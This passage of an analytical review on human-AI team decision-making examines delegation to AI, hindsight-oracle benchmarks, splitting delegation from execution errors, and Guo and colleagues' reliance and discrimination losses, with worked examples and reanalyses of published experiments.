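An estimate is calibrated for a group of items if it matches the average for that group. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that an allocator that compares a calibrated estimate of the person's chance of being right with the AI's confidence makes the best choices only if the groups are small enough that none mixes items where the person is the better choice with items where the AI is.

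In the worked example, the allocator's score rises as it divides the items into finer groups. An allocator that treats all 100 items as one group has only the overall accuracy rates, 67% for the person and 80% for the AI. Both figures are perfectly calibrated, and the allocator delegates everything and scores 80. Splitting the items into sure and unsure raises the score to 82. Suppose the 62 sure items consist of 40 salaried applicants and 22 self-employed ones. The AI is right on 36 of the salaried applicants and the person on 32, but the AI is right on only 15 of the self-employed applicants and the person on 21. An allocator that also uses this split delegates the salaried applicants and the unsure items, leaves the self-employed applicants to the person, and scores 36 + 29 + 21 = 86.

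This becomes harder the more expert the person is, because an expert may do better than the AI on many small, scattered kinds of case, and the allocator has to recognize all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that an allocator this detailed might contain so much of the person's knowledge that the team no longer needs the person.

Even the best system for allocating cases will make avoidable mistakes if the person knows things it can't observe. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of correctly diagnosing each of two patients with identical records. Their doctor has known one of them for years and has a 95% chance of diagnosing that patient correctly, but only a 45% chance with the other. The system has only the doctor's average of 70%, so it assigns both patients to the AI, even though the doctor is more likely than the AI to diagnose the familiar patient correctly.

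Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the two parties' answers suits such cases better than delegating to one of them. Letting the doctor choose would also use the hidden information, but the participants in Study 1 chose poorly even though they could see every image. The theorem also assumes that the person and the AI are both calibrated, which is hard to verify in practice. It has one practical implication that is easy to follow, which is that an allocator should receive the AI's prediction as an input. Madras and colleagues' system did this, but most later ones don't.

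### Lucky answers and unreachable ceilings

Scoring against the hindsight oracle assumes an allocator could have foreseen every right answer. Suppose the person and the AI both guess on 20 yes-or-no items. On average, each gets 10 right, and at least one of them is right on 15. The oracle therefore scores 15 on average, but nobody choosing in advance can expect more than 10.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever answers are partly a matter of chance. If the person's and the AI's errors on an item are independent, the oracle's expected score exceeds the best choice anyone could make in advance by

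(smaller chance of being right) × (1 − larger chance of being right)

Suppose that on some set of items a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The person is right and the AI wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of these items, so an oracle that picks whoever is right reaches 94%. Someone who has to choose in advance can do no better than always using the AI, which gives 80%. The less predictable the two parties are, the more room for improvement there seems to be when delegation is compared with the oracle.

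The gap between the oracle's score and the best achievable score varies. In Study 1, the AI's simple rule came within 2.9 points of the oracle, so luck accounts for at most about 2.9 points of the oracle's score. In the worked example, the best rule based on the person's feeling of doubt falls ten items short of the oracle, and the table doesn't show whether any better information exists.

A researcher can remove some of the luck by having the person answer every item twice, without advice or feedback in between. The researcher works out the oracle's allocation from the first answers and scores it on the second. In the control group imagined earlier, people abandoned a correct answer on 1 of the 12 items that only the person gets right, so the oracle would get 36 of the 37 decisive items right instead of all 37. Nalisnick and colleagues note that with enough independent answers, a researcher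 could recover the person's actual chance of giving each answer. But people remember what they said, so a second answer soon after the first will make them look more consistent than they are.

If an AI always gives the same answer to the same item, running it repeatedly doesn't help researchers estimate its chance of success on that item. They have to estimate it from similar items, or from the AI's own confidence if that has proved accurate.

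Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, allocated images in this way. They used data from a 2019 experiment in which the AI was again right on 77 of 100 images, and fitted a line that predicts a person's accuracy from the AI's score:

person's expected accuracy = 0.44 + 0.31 × AI's score

If the AI's score for an image is 0.9, a person's expected accuracy is 0.72, so the AI should handle the image. If the score is 0.4, the person's expected accuracy is 0.56, so the person should handle it. The AI and the person have equal expected accuracy at a score of about 0.64.

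They also let several people work on the same image and varied the human time available from none to enough for two people per image. With enough time for one person per image, the best plan left the 64 easiest images to the AI, gave the next 16 to one person with AI advice, and assigned four or five people to each of the 20 hardest. In simulations, their method was 19.5 points more accurate than having one person classify each image, while using the AI for everything was 8.9 points more accurate. Some of the 19.5-point gain comes from putting several people on the hard images, so it isn't a fair target for one person deciding what to delegate. The researchers also fitted their lines to the same 100 images used in the simulations, which may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

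A benchmark based on estimated chances can also be too easy to beat. In the worked example, the benchmark would be 80 if the estimates used only overall averages, 82 if they also used whether the person felt sure, and 86 if they used the type of applicant as well. A person who scored 84 would beat the first two benchmarks but not the third. Researchers who use such a benchmark should therefore report both the information behind it and the hindsight score.

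## Splitting team error into delegation errors and execution errors

A team's accuracy shows how many results were wrong but not what would have prevented the errors. Some errors happen because an item went to the wrong team member, while others would have happened whoever handled it.

To sort them, take each wrong result and ask whether the other party would have got it right. If so, it is a delegation error. If not, it is an execution error. The team in the worked example gets 24 items wrong. The person kept 12 that only the AI would have got right and handed over 4 that only they would have got right, which makes 16 delegation errors. The remaining 8 are execution errors, because neither party could do them. As an identity:

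team error = error of the best allocation + loss from misallocation

24 = 8 + (12 + 4)

The hindsight oracle's allocation is the best and scores 92. The two numbers in brackets show which way the person errs. Correcting only the 12 items the person wrongly kept would raise the team's score from 76 to 88, while correcting only the 4 they wrongly handed to the AI would raise it to 80.

### When people do worse on the items they keep

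The identity assumes that each party does as well in the team as it does alone. A fixed AI model usually does, but people may do worse or better when left with mostly difficult items.

Suppose the person in the example gets 3 of the kept items wrong that they would get right when working alone. Total error rises to 27, and the identity needs a third term:

team error = error of the best allocation + loss from misallocation + loss from changed performance

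27 = 8 + 16 + 3

A researcher needs three scores to calculate the terms, which are the oracle's score (92), the score the team would get if both parties did as well as they do alone (76), and the team's actual score (73). The third term is a net figure, so it is negative if people do better on the items they keep than they do alone.

These 3 errors count as execution errors. But if the AI can also do those items, someone who asks only whether the other party could have done them would count the errors as delegation errors, for a total of 19 instead of 16. A manager might then tell the person to delegate more, although the person can do these items and only slipped.

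Telling delegation errors from execution errors requires solo answers to the same items, either from the same people in a separate session or from a randomly assigned group. With a separate group, comparing average accuracy on each item can mislead. If half of each group recognizes a photograph, and people who can delegate keep it only when they recognize it, everyone who keeps it will get it right. The solo average will be lower because it includes people who didn't recognize the photograph, so delegation will seem to have improved people's work even though it only changed which people answered.

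For a fairer comparison, the researcher asks the solo group which items they would hand over and has them answer everything. Their accuracy on the items they would have kept is then compared with the delegating group's accuracy on the items it kept. In the example, the solo group would get 45 of 60 such items right and the delegating group 42. An 80% chance of detecting a difference this small requires about 1,250 answers to such items in each group, and more once the calculation allows for several answers coming from the same person.

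### Whether delegation changes how well people work

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 196 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Their AI was a learning-to-defer system, trained on earlier human answers to choose which images to delegate. People in one group each classified 20 images that they knew the AI had delegated. A second group classified images from the same delegated set without knowing that the AI had delegated them. A third group classified 20 images drawn at random from the whole test set.

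| Who classified | Which images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People told about the delegation | Delegated | 84.5% |
| People not told | Delegated | 83.7% |
| People working alone | Random | 67.1% |
| AI | Delegated | 60% |
| AI | All | 75.8% |
| Team | All | 80.0% |

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improves people's performance. However, the 67.1% and the 84.5% come from different images, and the AI delegated the ones it predicted people would do well on. The two groups that worked on delegated images did almost equally well, so knowing about the delegation made no detectable difference. People probably scored higher because they were given images that suited them, rather than because they worked better.

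The accuracy figures also imply that the AI delegated about 17% of the images. People were 24.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those images, which accounts for the team's 4.2-point advantage over the AI. If people get 84% of the delegated images right and 64% of the rest, they average 67% overall. The control group's result can therefore be explained without assuming that anyone worked better or worse.

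Hemmer and colleagues propose that delegation also raised people's self-efficacy (their confidence that they could do the task), which helped them perform better. Participants with delegated images did report higher self-efficacy (about 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.6). But they reported this after finishing the task, so their confidence may have come from having just classified 20 easier images. Even if the proposed explanation is right, it accounts for only about 0.5 of the 3.4 extra images that the informed group classified correctly.

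The experiment could provide a more direct test. Some of the control group's random images must also have been in the delegated set. If the control group was less accurate on those images than people who saw only delegated ones, then seeing only delegated images changed how well people worked.

Accuracy on delegated items is easy to mistake for team accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues from the first section, describes what appears to be this experiment and gives the team's accuracy as 84%, but that is roughly how accurate people were on the delegated images. The team as a whole reached 80%.

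Separating better delegation from better execution is harder when people do the delegating. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age, education, occupation and working hours. One group had no further information. A second could also see how income varied with these attributes (data information), a third could see how the AI's accuracy varied with them (AI information), and a fourth could see both.

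Participants decided which of 12 cases to delegate to the AI, then classified all 12 themselves. Each team's score combined the AI's answers on the delegated cases with the person's answers on the rest.

Team accuracy was 7.2 points higher for people with both kinds of information than for the control group. Data information alone added 1.7 points and AI information alone added 2.5, but neither gain was significant. No group showed complementary performance.

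Spitzer and colleagues attribute the 7.2-point gain to more effective delegation, because the number of delegated cases did not rise significantly. It rose by about 0.7 out of 12, which would explain only 1.7 points of the gain even if the AI was 30 points more accurate than people on those extra cases. Some of the rest may have come from people getting better at the cases they kept. Someone who learns which occupations usually pay more than $50,000 can use that knowledge to classify people as well as to decide what to delegate.

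The group with only data information offers a partial check. It delegated about 0.85 fewer cases than the control group, which would have lowered its team accuracy by around 1.4 points if the AI was 20 points more accurate than people. Adding this to its 1.7-point gain gives about 3 points that better work by people might explain. If data information helped people's own work equally when they also had AI information, better allocation and the slight rise in delegation would account for about 4 of the 7.2 points. These are rough guesses, with about 60 people in each group. Every participant classified every case, so the experiment collected the data for a proper answer, but the reported tests compare team accuracy, the number of delegated cases and mental effort, not people's accuracy on their own.

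The design required participants to classify every case, even those they delegated, so delegating more could not affect their performance by leaving them fewer cases to work on.

Some evidence suggests that relying on AI can change how much effort people put in. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build skills with AI, summarizes earlier findings that people who defer to AI scrutinize less and use less of their own knowledge. It also cites a study in which workers who saw AI as complementing their effort worked harder after it was introduced, while those who saw it as a substitute did not. Neither finding measures how many extra errors people make on the items they don't delegate.

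### Review that repairs or adds errors

People often check the AI's work after delegating it. In the worked example, the AI gets 9 of its 40 items wrong, including the 4 that the person could have done. Suppose the person reviews all 40, corrects 2 of those 4 and changes 1 right answer to a wrong one. The team's errors fall from 24 to 23. The final results don't show that 4 items should have stayed with the person, or that the person redid some of the AI's work.

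*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who redo a task after detecting an AI error. In the model, letting workers reuse some of the AI's output, so that redoing the task took only 80% as much effort, had little effect on the quality of their work. To judge both the allocation and the review, researchers need to save the AI's original output as well as the final version.

Review can also change answers on which the person and the AI already agree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven answer-first studies of clinical diagnosis. The table applies the three-part identity to two of them. In this advice setting, "kept" means that clinicians kept their own answer. In the first, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions. In the second, clinicians rated short colonoscopy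 videos for potential bleeding.

| Source of error, as a share of all answers | Colorectal lesions | Potential bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI both wrong at first | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| Clinician kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Clinician gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Both right at first, final answer wrong | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Both wrong at first, final answer right | −2.3% | −0.1% |
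| Total error | 19.8% | 22.1% |

The last two sources of error make up the third term of the identity. In the colorectal study, clinicians abandoned 173 right answers that the AI agreed with but corrected 245 mistakes that it agreed with, so this term reduced the error rate by 0.7 points. That is about a fifth of the 3.4-point improvement from their first diagnoses to their final ones. In the bleeding study, clinicians abandoned 53 right answers that the AI agreed with and corrected only 4 such mistakes, which raised the error rate by about a point. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of these changes were just second thoughts.

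In more complex work, different parties may cause, notice and fix the same error. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked errors in three experiments run by a person and several AI agents. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. In one case, the person supplied the wrong data folder and the lead AI agent caught the mistake. Crediting the correction to the team without recording who made the error would hide that the AI was correcting the person's mistake.

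### What each kind of error calls for

The two clinical studies have similar error rates, but reducing the errors would take different remedies. In the bleeding study, more than half of the errors came from clinicians keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right, so they would gain most from learning when to accept its advice. In the colorectal study, most of the errors were on cases that both the clinician and the AI got wrong at first. Even if clinicians always chose the right answer whenever they or the AI had it, 13% of the diagnoses would still be wrong. Reducing that figure would require a better model or better-trained clinicians.

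Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians overrode the AI too often in the four studies where the team failed to beat it. In those studies, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice between 6 and 11 times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. The researchers instead explain some of their results by a "dominance trap", in which a much more accurate AI discourages people from correcting it. But encouraging these clinicians to correct the AI more would probably make the team's results worse.

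Teaching people where the AI fails can reduce delegation errors. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes research in which showing people which cases an AI handles well and which it handles badly improved team performance. Letting the AI allocate the items, as Hemmer and colleagues did, can also help. If people instead do worse on the items they keep than when they work without the AI, they may need more time, shorter sessions or better tools.

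Getting a better model to handle the items that neither party can do may not raise the team's score. Suppose the AI in the worked example is updated and can now do the 3 "neither" items that the person kept. The AI's score rises from 80 to 83 and the best possible team score from 92 to 95, but the team's actual score stays at 76 until the person hands those items over. Those 3 errors now count as delegation errors instead of execution errors, even though the person has done nothing differently.

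The best model for a team may also be less accurate on its own. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies people who delegate by category because they can't tell the cases within a category apart. It proves that there is no limit to how much better a model designed for this can be as a teammate than the model that performs best alone. In the worked example, the team scores 82 if the person delegates the 38 unsure items and keeps the 62 sure ones. Suppose a different model gets 34 of the unsure items right instead of 29, but only 40 of the sure items instead of 51. Its own score falls from 80 to 74, but the team's score rises to 87 because the person keeps the items it is worse at.

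Some delegation errors may be worth accepting. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that reviewing an AI's output can correct the current case, improve the reviewer's skill and provide feedback that improves the AI. The reviews that prevent the most errors today may not teach people or the AI the most. A hospital might likewise let trainees read some scans that its AI reads better. An assessment covering only one month would count the trainees' mistakes as delegation errors, even if the practice prevented more mistakes later.

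### Chance, shared errors and partial credit

Some delegation errors are just bad luck, because the hindsight oracle benefits from lucky answers. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 similar items right, the AI has a 90% chance, and their errors are independent. If the person sensibly delegates everything, the procedure still counts about 6 delegation errors.

If the person kept all 100 items instead, they would get about 40 wrong. The AI would have got 36 of those right but failed on 6 that the person got right, so delegating everything would have prevented only 30 errors net. The remedy is to calculate the loss from misallocation on each item as the better party's chance of being right minus the chosen party's chance, then add up the losses. The total is 0 if the person delegates all the items and 30 if they keep them all.

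A researcher cannot calculate the split from each party's accuracy alone. With the accuracies in the worked example, the share of items that neither party can do could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that researchers commonly assume people's errors and the AI's are independent once the correct answer is known. It finds this assumption most plausible for easy cases, where people make only occasional random slips. In the worked example, assuming independence for all items would put the "neither" share at 6.6%, close to the true 8%.

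It can be much less accurate with real data. In the colorectal study, the clinicians' first answers and the AI's were both wrong 1,371 times, compared with about 660 times if their errors had been unrelated. Someone who assumed unrelated errors would therefore far overestimate how much better choices could help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. When the person's information overlaps more with the AI's, the two together can outperform each alone over a narrower range of AI ability.

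For work that earns partial credit, such as a written report, the same split applies to lost points, and a single item can include both kinds of loss. Suppose the AI's report would score 80 out of 100 and the person's would normally score 70, but the person keeps the task and scores 65. Of the 35 missing points, 20 would be missing under either assignment, 10 are a delegation loss from keeping the task, and 5 are an execution loss from the person doing worse than usual.

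Average scores are not enough to separate delegation errors from execution errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis describes an experiment in which people's summaries scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI's 4.7 and the combination's 5.5, which is 0.3 points worse than people working alone. The best allocation would score at least 5.8, and more if the AI wrote some of the better summaries, but calculating how much more requires separate scores for the human and AI summaries of each text.

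### The order of subtraction

The three-part identity compares the allocation with how well people work alone, then subtracts the loss from changed performance. If the researcher used people's actual performance throughout, the same 27 errors could be split differently.

Suppose the 3 extra errors fall on items that both parties can do. If the person performed as well as they do alone but delegated the same items, the team would avoid 3 errors. If they delegated perfectly but still made the same slips on items they kept, the team would avoid 19, because the 3 items could go to the AI. Fixing both problems would also avoid 19. The split between misallocation and changed performance is therefore 19 and 0 if the researcher treats delegation as fixed first, and 16 and 3 if they treat performance as fixed first.

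There is no overlap if the 3 extra errors fall on items that only the person can do. Perfect delegation would then avoid 16 errors and restoring the person's usual performance would avoid another 3, in either order. Researchers should therefore report which kinds of item the extra errors fall on. If they need one figure for each problem, they can average the results from the two orders, which in the overlapping case gives 17.5 errors for misallocation and 1.5 for changed performance. But the separate figures are more useful to an organization deciding what to fix first, because in that case they show that better delegation alone would prevent all 19 avoidable errors.

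## Separating how much people rely from which items they choose

The 16 delegation errors in the worked example could have two causes. The person may use the AI too much or too little overall, or use it on the wrong items. Someone who uses a good AI too little may only need to hear how accurate it is, while someone who uses it on the wrong items needs help telling its good answers from its bad ones. Guo and colleagues designed their 2024 framework to measure how much each problem reduces performance.

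As the first section described, outcome-based definitions can make the same team look both over-reliant and under-reliant. Guo and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the usual definition, which mixes up a person's judgment of how often the AI is right in general with their judgment of whether to follow it on a particular item.

### The framework

Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. For each item, this decision-maker sees the item itself, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses one of the two answers. They know how likely each party is to be right given what they see, but they don't know the correct answer. The comparison uses these quantities:

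γ (reliance level) = share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's

R₀ (rational baseline) = average payoff of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher

R (rational benchmark) = highest average payoff from choosing between the two answers item by item

Rₘ (constrained benchmark) = highest average payoff from choosing item by item at the person's own reliance level γ

B = the average payoff people actually get

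To find Rₘ, a researcher ranks the disagreements by how much more the AI's answer is expected to pay than the person's. The rational decision-maker takes the AI's answer from the top of the list until they have used it as often as the person did. The losses are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of the most a team could gain over its better member. If the two losses add up to less than 1, the team shows complementary performance. People over-rely if γ is above the rational decision-maker's reliance level and under-rely if it is below.

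Guo and colleagues measure the reliance loss as lost payoff because the distance from the best reliance level can be misleading. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same poor payoff, so being far from the "best" level doesn't lower the payoff.

### The worked example under different assumptions

With hindsight, the baseline in the worked example is 80 and the benchmark is 92. The constrained benchmark is 84, the score calculated earlier for someone whose 17 switches are all useful. The person scored 76, so the reliance loss (92 − 84) and the discrimination loss (84 − 76) are each 8 points, or 67% of the possible 12-point gain.

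The best reliance level with hindsight is 25 out of 37, or 68%. The person's level is 46%, so they under-rely. The framework no longer classifies them as over-relying too, because it counts accepting the AI's wrong answers as part of the discrimination loss.

Now suppose the rational decision-maker knows only whether the person felt sure. The benchmark is still 82, reached by using the AI's answer in all 23 disagreements where the person felt unsure. At the person's own reliance level, the rational decision-maker can use the AI's answer in only 17 of those 23. The AI is right in 19 of the 23, so on average its 17 answers include 14.0 right ones, and the person's answers on the other 6 include 1.0. Adding the 8 sure disagreements that the person gets right and the 55 items that both get right makes 78.1. The reliance loss is 3.9 points and the discrimination loss is 2.1.

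The table adds two other assumptions, including the allocation section's split of sure items into salaried and self-employed applicants. Each loss is the number of right answers lost out of 100.

| What the rational decision-maker knows | Best reliance level | Benchmark | Benchmark at 46% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 100% | 80 | 73.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
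| Whether the person felt sure | 62% | 82 | 78.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Sureness and type of applicant | about 80% | 86 | about 78 | about 8 | about 2 |
| Every result in advance | 68% | 92 | 84 | 8 | 8 |

The person's behaviour is the same in every row, but the diagnosis changes. With hindsight, the two problems look equally serious. If the person has only sureness to judge by, their larger problem is using the AI too seldom, and much of the hindsight discrimination loss comes from mistakes they could not have foreseen.

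The negative loss in the top row means the person scored 3 points more than someone who switched equally often at random. Unless they were lucky, they must have used some information besides overall accuracy.

Adding the type of applicant increases the reliance loss but hardly changes the discrimination loss. Given this information, the AI should also decide the cases of salaried applicants about whom the person felt sure, which requires more switching. Information about individual items therefore doesn't always add to the discrimination loss.

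I think the most useful row matches what people could see and had a fair chance to learn. If the application form gives the applicant's occupation and loan officers have seen hundreds of past results, we can reasonably expect them to use the occupation. An officer on their first day might only be able to use how sure they feel.

### What each loss does and doesn't measure

The reliance loss is the number of points lost by someone who relies on the AI too much or too little but otherwise chooses perfectly. It doesn't measure what a real person would gain by using the AI more. The hindsight reliance loss is 8 points, but a person who reached the ideal 68% by switching to the AI's answer in 8 more disagreements, picked at random, would gain only about 1.6 points. They could gain the rest only if they also knew which items to switch on.

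Two people equally far above and below the best reliance level can also lose very different numbers of points. When sureness is the only information used to decide when to switch, the person switches 6 fewer times than is best and loses 3.9 points. Someone who switched in all 23 unsure disagreements and in 6 sure ones would switch 6 more times than is best but lose only 0.9 points, because the person and the AI do about equally well when the person feels sure.

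Each participant needs their own constrained benchmark. Suppose one person always keeps their own answer on the items in the worked example, and another always takes the AI's. They score 67 and 80, an average of 8.5 points below the benchmark of 82. Neither could score higher at their reliance level, so all 8.5 points are reliance loss. If a researcher instead used the pair's average reliance level of 50%, the constrained benchmark would be 79.1, and 5.6 of the 8.5 points would wrongly count as discrimination loss.

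These two people have no discrimination loss, but they never made a choice that would show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

The scaled losses become unstable when a team has little to gain. With sureness as the only information, the benchmark is only 2 points above the baseline, so losses of 3.9 and 2.1 points become 196% and 104%. Reporting the losses in points as well keeps small losses from looking large.

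### Estimating the benchmarks

Guo and colleagues explain the estimation with an imaginary study in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI, giving 4,000 observations. The baseline is easy to calculate because it requires only the average payoffs of the human and the AI. The benchmark requires the chance that each is right in every situation the decision-maker might see.

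If there are only a few possible situations, such as "sure" and "unsure", the researcher can count how often each party was right in each one. But a defendant's profile or a hotel review may appear only once in the data, or always with the same correct answer. If the researcher treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, the rational decision-maker appears to know every time who will be right. This overfitted estimate is an upper bound on the benchmark, and it has the same weakness as the hindsight oracle.

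For a lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar situations with a standard clustering method and find the better choice for each group. Grouping discards some information, so the estimate should be no higher than the true benchmark. But if the groups are too small, the estimate can be too high. Suppose a group has five disagreements on yes-or-no items, and the person and the AI are equally likely to be right in each. Picking whichever did better on those five will seem to give 3.4 right answers on average, but no choice can be expected to give more than 2.5 on five new items. With 50 disagreements, the same method gives about 27.8 instead of 25, which is a much smaller overestimate proportionally.

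Cross-validation shows whether the groups are too small. The researcher forms the groups and makes the choices using one part of the data, then scores those choices on the rest. More groups capture more information but widen the gap between the scores on the two parts. Guo and colleagues choose the number of groups by balancing these effects.

They estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the observations and recalculates all the quantities for each one. The bootstrap doesn't correct overfitting, because every sample has the same problem. As in the radiology study, it is safer to resample whole participants than single observations.

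### Three reanalyses

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. They used the overfitted upper bound for the main results, then checked those results with grouped data.

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan concluded that people did better and trusted the AI more, measured by how often they accepted its answers, when it gave them more information. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the five conditions in which people saw the AI's answer. The AI alone scored higher than the people using it in almost every comparison, and higher even than the constrained benchmark. The full benchmark was only slightly above the AI, so even a perfectly rational person would have gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

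Two of the conditions show why it can help to separate the losses. People who saw the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to people who saw a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize when the AI was the better choice. How it helped isn't obvious, because the figure was the same for every review, but people may have compared it with how sure they felt about each one.

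The second experiment came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal and colleagues. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the part that used questions from a law school admission test, each with four possible answers. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as accurate as people and compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. Teams of a person and the AI did better than either alone in every condition, but explanations brought no significant improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI.

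Guo and colleagues found that people used the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but that this accounted for only a small part of the loss. The constrained benchmark was very close to the full benchmark, and most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong items. The extra reliance may have caused so little loss partly because there were four possible answers. The person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and then it doesn't matter which of their answers the person chooses.

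The overfitted benchmark probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, but discrimination was still the main source of loss even when Guo and colleagues grouped the data. Warning these people to trust the AI less would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show when the AI tends to succeed or fail, not just how it reached its answer.

The third reanalysis is less convincing. In an experiment published in 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others answered before seeing it. Everyone gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

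Guo and colleagues report that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. However, in their appendix, which repeats the analysis with grouped data, they report the opposite result for reliance loss, yet state that the grouped analysis supports all the main conclusions. One of the two descriptions may be a mistake. Until someone resolves this, the reanalysis is not good evidence that answering first brings people's reliance closer to the right level.

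They also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers. Part of this difference may come from the scoring formula, which was 1 − (answer − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.75 without knowing anything about the defendants. A person giving yes-or-no answers has to be right 75% of the time to match that score.

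### Delegating more and delegating better

The framework assumes that people see the AI's answer, but a researcher can adapt it to delegation by replacing the reliance level with the delegation rate. If sureness is the only information in the worked example, the benchmark is still 82, and the best score with 40 hand-overs is the 81.9 found earlier. The reliance loss is therefore 0.1, and the discrimination loss is 5.9.

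In the advice setting, the same person, again scoring 76, had losses of 3.9 and 2.1. The person delegates about the right number of items, but for 23 of the 40 items they delegate, the choice makes no difference. The advice setting excludes those items, and there the person seems to use the AI too little. Neither diagnosis is wrong, but advising this person to delegate more would not help, while advising them to accept more of the AI's answers might.

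*Enhancing AI Use*, by Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, tested what affects how often people delegate and how well they choose what to delegate. Each participant classified 100 images and decided, after classifying each one, whether to delegate it, for a total of 56,000 decisions. Their earlier conference paper, *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI* (2022), explained that the experiment randomly varied two kinds of information among 560 people. Before each decision, some saw the AI's certainty (its estimated chance of being right on that image). After each decision, some saw the AI's outcome (whether it had been right). The rest saw both or neither.

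The table gives the averages implied by the regressions in the supplement to *Enhancing AI Use*.

| Information shown | Delegation frequency | Delegation effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| Certainty only | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Outcome only | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

In the main statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between images, showing certainty alone raised the odds of delegating by 57% but did not significantly improve effectiveness. Showing outcomes alone lowered the odds by 33% and made delegation less effective. Showing both raised the odds by 91% compared with showing neither, and significantly improved effectiveness. According to *Enhancing AI Use*, the accuracy of the person and AI together improved only when people saw both.

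Taudien and colleagues suggest this is because people use the certainty score to form an expectation for each image, which the outcome then confirms or corrects. Someone who sees only outcomes learns that the AI has made mistakes but not when the next one is likely. They may then avoid the AI even where it would do well.

It is less clear that people became better at choosing which images to delegate. Effectiveness is so low in every group that it probably measures useful hand-overs as a share of all images. If so, 35% of hand-overs were useful when people saw neither kind of information (6.9 out of 19.5) and 33% when they saw both (9.6 out of 29.2). Effectiveness would then have risen because people delegated more, not because they chose better. The drop from 35% to 33% wouldn't mean that they chose worse, since people who delegate more usually have to include some less suitable images.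 Comparing each group with the best possible choices at its own delegation rate would show whether the discrimination loss fell.

There is also moderate evidence that the two kinds of information work better together than their separate effects would suggest. This extra benefit was significant at the 5% level for effectiveness, but only at the 10% level for frequency. It was significant in the second 50 images but not in the first 50, and Taudien and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned over time. However, the estimates for the two halves are imprecise enough that the change could be due to chance.

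### When there is no independent answer

The framework needs each person's own answer to decide what counts as a disagreement. Most recent studies of appropriate reliance collect this answer. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies had people answer before seeing the advice. When a study hasn't done this, a researcher can use answers from a group that worked without the advice, but the reliance level is then hard to interpret.

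Suppose that half of people working alone get a yes-or-no item right and the AI gets it wrong. A second group sees the AI's answer but ignores it, so half of them also get the item right. The researcher pairs each member of the second group with a random answer from the first. Among the pairs where that answer differs from the AI's, half of the second group's answers will match the AI's. The researcher will calculate a reliance level of 50%, although the AI influenced nobody.

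This matters for the reanalyses because Guo and colleagues describe the person's own answer as a draw from the distribution of human answers to each item. If the draws come from other people, some of the advice counted as accepted may be answers that participants would have given anyway. The overall scores do not have this problem, since people's actual payoff and the baseline it is compared with require only averages.

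### Later extensions

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two answers doesn't suit every task, particularly when people can give a number between their own estimate and the AI's. Such a choice also leaves out answers that neither the person nor the AI first proposed. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a view of reliance as accepting or rejecting the AI's output. This view comes from studies of AI systems that predict a single label, and it fits poorly when a person uses only parts of a long written answer.

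Their later work removes this restriction by asking how much a piece of information could improve decisions of any kind. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with a piece of information than with people's decisions alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, develop this into a general measure:

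added value of information V = best payoff from using the decisions and V together − best payoff from using the decisions alone

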